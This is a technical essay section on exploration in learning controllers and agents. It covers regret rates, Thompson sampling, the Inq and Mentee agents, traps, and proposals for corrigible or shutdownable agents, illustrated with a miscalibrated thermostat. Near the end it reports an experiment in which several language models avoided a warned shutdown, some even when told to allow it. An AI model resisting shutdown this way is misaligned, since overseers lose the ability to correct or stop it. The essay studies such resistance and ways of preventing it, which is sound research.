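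The earlier calculation of regret puts the best constant variance for such a signal at about 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T over T periods. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show that regret still grows at about this rate if the variance falls as t^(−1/2), for example from 1 in the first period to 0.1 in the 100th and 0.01 in the 10,000th. With this schedule, the controller doesn't need to know T in advance. Their result relies on the loss per period from acting on the estimates being proportional to the square of their error once the estimates are accurate enough.

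A more defensive controller, designed to work for every system consistent with its estimates, has a weaker long-run guarantee. The bound on its loss is proportional to the estimation error rather than to its square. Its test signal should therefore fade as t^(−1/3), and its regret bound grows like T^(2/3). Over a million periods, that bound is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for certainty equivalence, again ignoring constants. But the defensive controller can handle much larger errors, while certainty equivalence needs a fairly accurate model before anyone can guarantee that it keeps the system stable. It therefore makes sense to start with the defensive controller and switch later.

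No cleverer way of testing improves on the √T growth in general. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that for almost any linear system and any method, some nearby system forces regret of order

√(m²·n·T)

for m inputs and n states, and that certainty equivalence with random noise achieves this rate. The logarithmic regret described earlier is possible only in special cases, such as systems that satisfy controller identifiability. Their guarantee covers every system that some fixed gain can stabilise. This includes the room with the loose duct, which is stable by itself. The bound that Mania and colleagues use requires an input that can move the system to any state, so it doesn't cover a heating unit that does nothing.

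Random noise works well in linear systems because a small push already shows what a large one would do. In other problems, an agent may have to make 30 unusual moves in a row before it sees anything new. If it has a 50% chance of making each move, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts.

### Rewards for information

Noise tests the system whether or not the moment is convenient, but a planner can choose when to test if the objective it minimizes includes its own uncertainty. *Dual Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Disturbances*, by Cai and Ydstie, describes a controller that plans several periods ahead and adds to its objective, for each period, the expected squared prediction error due to uncertainty. It also accounts for how its actions would reduce that uncertainty. A strong action increases the added term immediately but reduces it later, so minimizing the term leads to both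 caution and probing.

In one test, the system had a = 1 and b = 2, and the planners started with estimates of 3 and 6. The certainty-equivalent planner pushed the input to its limits and caused a spike in the output, after which its estimates came close to the true values. When the noise also had a slight bias that neither planner's model included, the certainty-equivalent planner's estimate of b turned negative and it lost control of the system. The planner that accounted for its uncertainty performed about as well as one given the true values, both with and without the bias.

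This planner never found the true values, though, and its estimates went to about 1.7 and 0.015. A planner rewarded for information only as a way to improve control leaves errors in place when correcting them doesn't seem worthwhile. A short simulation can't show whether those errors would stay harmless under another goal. The planner also has to solve a harder optimisation problem in every period.

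### Thompson sampling and Inq

In Thompson sampling, the agent acts as if a randomly drawn model were true. This requires no separate experiments and prevents a run of bad luck from ending the search. The greedy learner abandons the unknown option after a single failure, but an agent using Thompson sampling would choose it again with a probability of 25 percent.

Cohen and colleagues explain why Thompson sampling works even in very general environments, if the agent follows each model it draws for longer and longer stretches. The true model never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. If a false model predicts more reward, the agent refutes it by drawing it and trying what it recommends. The agent's average shortfall therefore goes to zero, a property called weak asymptotic optimality. But, as in the alignment bandit, Thompson sampling never takes an action that is useful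 only for learning. Simchowitz and Foster also note that it is hard to compute for linear control problems.

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, does take such actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed it to explore more when it expects to learn more. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of them the plan that would teach it the most in m steps. If it expects to gain V units of information from an expedition, it takes the expedition's next action with probability

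min{ 1/(m²·(m + 1)), η·V }

where η is a constant that the designer sets. The first expression keeps the probabilities for all expeditions from adding up to more than 1. Otherwise Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward.

This solves the problem of the agent with the dogmatic prior, which never stopped pressing the left button because it gave a 91 percent probability to a world where the right button ends all rewards. Suppose the only other possibility is that the right button pays 0.8. One press would reveal which is true, for an expected information gain of 0.305 nats. With η = 0.1, Inq presses the right button with a probability of at least 3 percent per step, so it has about a 95 percent chance of doing so within 100 steps. Pressing the left button doesn't reduce the expected information gain, so the incentive to test the right button remains until Inq presses it.

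Inq's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has a limited amount to learn and its exploration probability tends to zero. Its shortfall also tends to zero in every computable environment, not just on average. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic agent can achieve this. But there is no guaranteed limit on how long this takes. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition, and for a ten-step expedition the probability of continuing is at most 1 in 1,100 each time. The chance of completing the expedition from a given start could be as low as about 10⁻³⁰.

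### Limited memory

An agent can also escape a false estimate by discarding the data that hold it there. For the dosing problem, in which the doctor got stuck in 20 percent of runs, Keskin and Zeevi keep the doctor's rule but change which readings count. The doctor gives the same dose to a whole block of n patients and makes the block long enough that

n·u² ≥ c·ln(t)

where u is the difference from the standard dose, t is the number of patients treated by the end of the block, and c is a constant. The doctor then estimates the patients' sensitivity from this block alone and sets the next dose.

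A dose close to the standard one gives little information per patient, so the rule extends the block until it contains enough. The next estimate is then about as accurate as any other, regardless of the previous estimate. In simulations with c = 250, more than 95 percent of 2,000 runs came within 5 percent of the true sensitivity. Keskin and Zeevi prove that if the sensitivity is constant, the rule's estimates converge to it unless it equals the uninformative value. They also prove that the rule can track a sensitivity that moves steadily away from that value.

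The doctor always gives the dose that looks best, but the wait between updates can be very long. If the first block of 200 patients leads to a dose only 0.1 above the standard, the next block lasts about 317,000 patients. Discarding data also makes the estimate less accurate. After 10,000 patients, its variance is about ten times what it would be for a doctor who used all the data and happened not to get stuck. The proofs cover one unknown parameter, and the case of several remains open.

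### Freezing the estimates

Engineers often give the opposite advice, which is to stop updating while the data are uninformative. A learning rule that discounts old data by 1 percent per period also raises its uncertainty by about 1 percent in each period without informative data. After 500 such periods, the uncertainty is 152 times as large, and even a small disturbance then moves the estimates a long way, which can start bursting. A controller avoids this by holding both its estimates and its uncertainty constant until the signals move by some minimum amount.

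Cai and Ydstie's example shows how much harm updating can do. The false starting values of 3 and 6 imply a gain of −0.49, and the best gain is −0.41. A controller that kept those starting values would have had a running cost only 2.7 percent above the minimum. The certainty-equivalent planner started with very large uncertainty, relied heavily on its first few readings, and drove the input to its limits.

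Freezing is right for a thoroughly tested controller whose system is known to change slowly and whose output has to stay constant. A paper mill can't vary the thickness of its paper all day to keep its model up to date. Testing is right if nobody has checked the model away from its usual operating point, if the system may have changed since the last check, or if the controller is about to get a new goal. Freezing the agent with the loose duct would preserve its mistake.

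The two kinds of advice are compatible because both address uninformative data. A controller can run tests on a fixed schedule, update its estimates from the test readings, and hold them constant between tests. It should still compare its predictions with its readings between tests, since a sudden mismatch is a reason to test early.

### Experiments that destroy the experimenter

The main objection to all this testing is that some experiments can't be repeated. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can't get back to the other states, and much of reinforcement learning theory assumes there are none. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved what happens to an agent like Inq when traps are possible.

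Their theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible. For any given event, such an agent will, with probability one, either make it happen or lose access to it. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some plan of fixed length would bring it about with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, such as the one using Thompson sampling, the situation has to recur in a positive share of all periods.

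The event can be the agent's own destruction. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has usually lost most of its other abilities too, so Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated.

The proof reverses the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent has tried some plan 50 times, with poor results, and never tries it again. There is a computable world that behaves exactly like the real one until the plan's 51st trial and then gives the maximum reward forever. This world fits everything the agent has seen, so an agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable world has to try the plan again. The same argument applies after any number of trials, so the agent tries every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has a 0.1 percent chance of killing the agent each time it is tried, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 trials and a 0.005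 percent chance of surviving 10,000.

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and in a trap all policies are equally bad.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't rule out all experiments. It doesn't apply to a thermostat whose designers know that no dial setting can damage the heater, because the thermostat never has to consider worlds in which the 51st trial brings an enormous reward. The theorem also doesn't establish when the disaster will happen. But it shows that an agent has to leave some questions unanswered to be safe, and something other than its own trials has to determine which ones.

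### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee holds beliefs about the environment and the mentor's behavior. In each period, it calculates how much it would learn from handing over control for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action that looks best.

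They assume that Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted and that its prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Under these assumptions, they prove that Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero, because it too has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that, in the long run, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. If following the mentor would teach Mentee nothing more, it knows what the mentor's policy is worth and can switch to it whenever its own plan looks worse. It can also do better than the mentor.

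In the experiment, agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Each dispenser gave a reward of 1 on 75 percent of visits. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor, Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, another agent that explores for information. Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 percent of its steps.

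Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it acts alone it has no such protection. It may generalise badly and enter a trap that the mentor never had reason to approach. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and agree that a mentor who can veto dangerous actions would be a better safeguard if the mentor could reliably recognise them. They defend Mentee by arguing that a person may avoid a complicated disaster simply by doing familiar things, without being able to recognise the first steps towards it.

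Mentee defers less often over time, which helps a busy mentor but also gives Mentee the same weakness as the overconfident robot in the off-switch game. If Mentee underestimates how much it has left to learn, it stops asking too early, and the design gives the mentor no way to interrupt.

### Correctability without uncertainty

Another approach is to make an agent accept correction even when it is certain that it is right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate objectives in order of priority:

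1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that a higher-priority objective always outweighs the lower ones. For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and task values lie between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores +10 and acting without it scores −10, a difference of 20. Lying, irreversible actions and the task together can change the score by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so no task is valuable enough to justify acting without approval. Unlike in the off-switch game, the assistant's uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison.

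For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone and tells no lies, even if the person makes mistakes. One drawback is that someone has to approve every action. Another is that a real system would have to learn the five objectives from data, which introduces errors. With the weights above, scores run from −29 to 17, and an error of 0.01 in the learned score plus another 0.01 in planning already raises the proven upper limit on the probability of failure to about 8 percent at best.

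The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. In the version of July 2025, it requires each safety margin to exceed

2·(sum of the weights)·γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is multiplied by its largest possible value. The margin for the fourth objective is always smaller than that objective's weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. A payoff two rounds away then counts for about 1 percent of its value, so the theorem covers only agents that hardly plan ahead.

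Nayebi also shows that a correctable agent need not be beneficial. An assistant that always waits for its overseer's approval still does harm if the overseer approves harmful actions, so a further result assumes an overseer who refuses whenever refusing is better on the available information. No program can decide whether an agent will ever break the rules for every agent that someone has tampered with, since that program would also solve the halting problem, but it is feasible to check whether an agent breaks them within a fixed number of steps.

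Another approach is to give an agent preferences only between courses of events of the same length, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). Such an agent prefers collecting two coins to one in a five-step game, but has no preference between a five-step game and a two-step one. It therefore has no reason to resist shutdown for the sake of what it could do later. The proposal responds to an earlier theorem of Thornley's, which shows that, under fairly ordinary assumptions about rational choice, an agent that doesn't mind tampering with its off switch will do so whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on.

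Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Cullen and colleagues rewarded agents for varying the length of their games while collecting as many coins as possible at each length. In small grid worlds, the agents came close to the ideal on both counts. Thorstad objects that agents trained this way can collect far fewer coins overall. If the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100, an ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 100, while the trained agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it judges the agent separately at each length. Their results also leave open whether the training would work for agents far more capable than those in a grid world.

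Whether such training is worth its drawbacks depends on how strongly agents resist shutdown without it. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When told to allow it, o3 still avoided shutdown in 2 percent of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 percent. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining exactly how to comply removed the resistance in all three models tested. Giving clear instructions is much easier than training a new kind of preference, but a result from one harmless task doesn't guarantee compliance when more is at stake.

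### Permitting correction and seeking it

People can correct only the mistakes they have some way of noticing, so an agent that permits every correction may still never receive one. Anyone can turn off the thermostat with the loose duct, but nobody does, because the room is at the right temperature and the log matches the predictions.

Nate Soares and colleagues originally defined corrigibility in 2015. By Thorstad's summary, their definition requires an agent to tolerate or assist attempts to change it, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. Thornley's agent need not make such repairs. It has no preference about when it stops, so it has no reason to disable its off switch or to mend a broken one.

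Nayebi's assistant comes closer, since it asks before acting and keeps its off switch working. But its third objective is fully met if every statement it makes is true, so an assistant that makes no statements also meets it. It could ask for approval to run the heating without mentioning that nobody has checked the duct for years.

Seeking correction can also be dangerous, because an agent that wants a particular correction may manipulate people into making it. Thornley therefore requires that the agent not try to prevent or cause a shutdown. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause one, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe should encourage people to stop it. A safer aim is to seek evidence without favouring any particular result. The agent can report which of its assumptions its data have never tested, and let people decide whether to test them. The thermostat could produce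 this report from its own log. Its readings determine a − 0.618·b but not a or b separately, and the unit has not been off since it was installed.

### The remedies applied to the loose duct

The agent with the loose duct believes that a = b = 1 and uses u = −0.618·x, while in truth a = 0.382 and b = 0. Its predictions are perfect and it wastes 0.447 per period. What it needs is a departure from its rule. If S is the sum of the squared departures so far and v is the variance of its belief about b, its estimate of b falls on average from 1 to

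1 / (1 + v·S)

Reducing it to 0.1 requires S = 9/v. The table compares an agent that recognizes how uncertain it is about b (v = 0.72, from the earlier example) with an overconfident one (v = 0.001). We assume that both keep their old gain during the tests and that a period lasts 15 minutes.

| Remedy | v = 0.72 | v = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Test signal with variance t^(−1/2) | 48 periods (12 hours) | 20 million periods (580 years) |
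| Unit switched off | 28 periods (7 hours) | 20,000 periods (7 months) |
| Reward for information | tests if a nat is worth more than 7.3 | tests if a nat is worth more than about 5,200 |
| Thompson sampling | a low draw of b cuts the gain from 0.62 to 0.09 | a low draw changes the gain by less than 0.01 |
| Frozen estimates | never | never |

Almost any test works for the less certain agent. The random signal adds about 12 to its cost before the estimate reaches 0.1, and the agent recovers that within about 28 periods of turning the unit off. Testing by switching the unit off works faster and lowers its cost by 12 during the test, because the unit was only wasting fuel. Under the agent's own model, however, switching it off would add about 410. An agent that judges tests by its own model is therefore very unlikely to choose the best one, so someone else has to schedule it.

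The overconfident agent receives the same informative readings but gives them almost no weight. Rewards for information and Thompson sampling fail because both prompt testing only when the agent is uncertain. Limited memory can't help either agent while the gain stays fixed, because every block of readings then determines only the closed loop. It helps a great deal when combined with switching the unit off. An estimate from only the 28 readings taken with the unit off puts a at about 0.38, give or take 0.18, and so rejects the agent's value of 1 however confident the agent was.

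A mentor helps only by acting differently from the agent. If the mentor heats the room by the same rule as the agent, Mentee learns that rule, stops deferring to the mentor and keeps the false model. A mentor who turns the heating off at night unintentionally provides the missing test.

Nayebi's or Thornley's design would let the owner switch the unit off but wouldn't give the owner a reason to. The thermostat could provide that reason by reporting what it has never tested. The owner could then turn the unit off for one night, run a new estimator on the log, and know by morning that the heater had not been warming the room.
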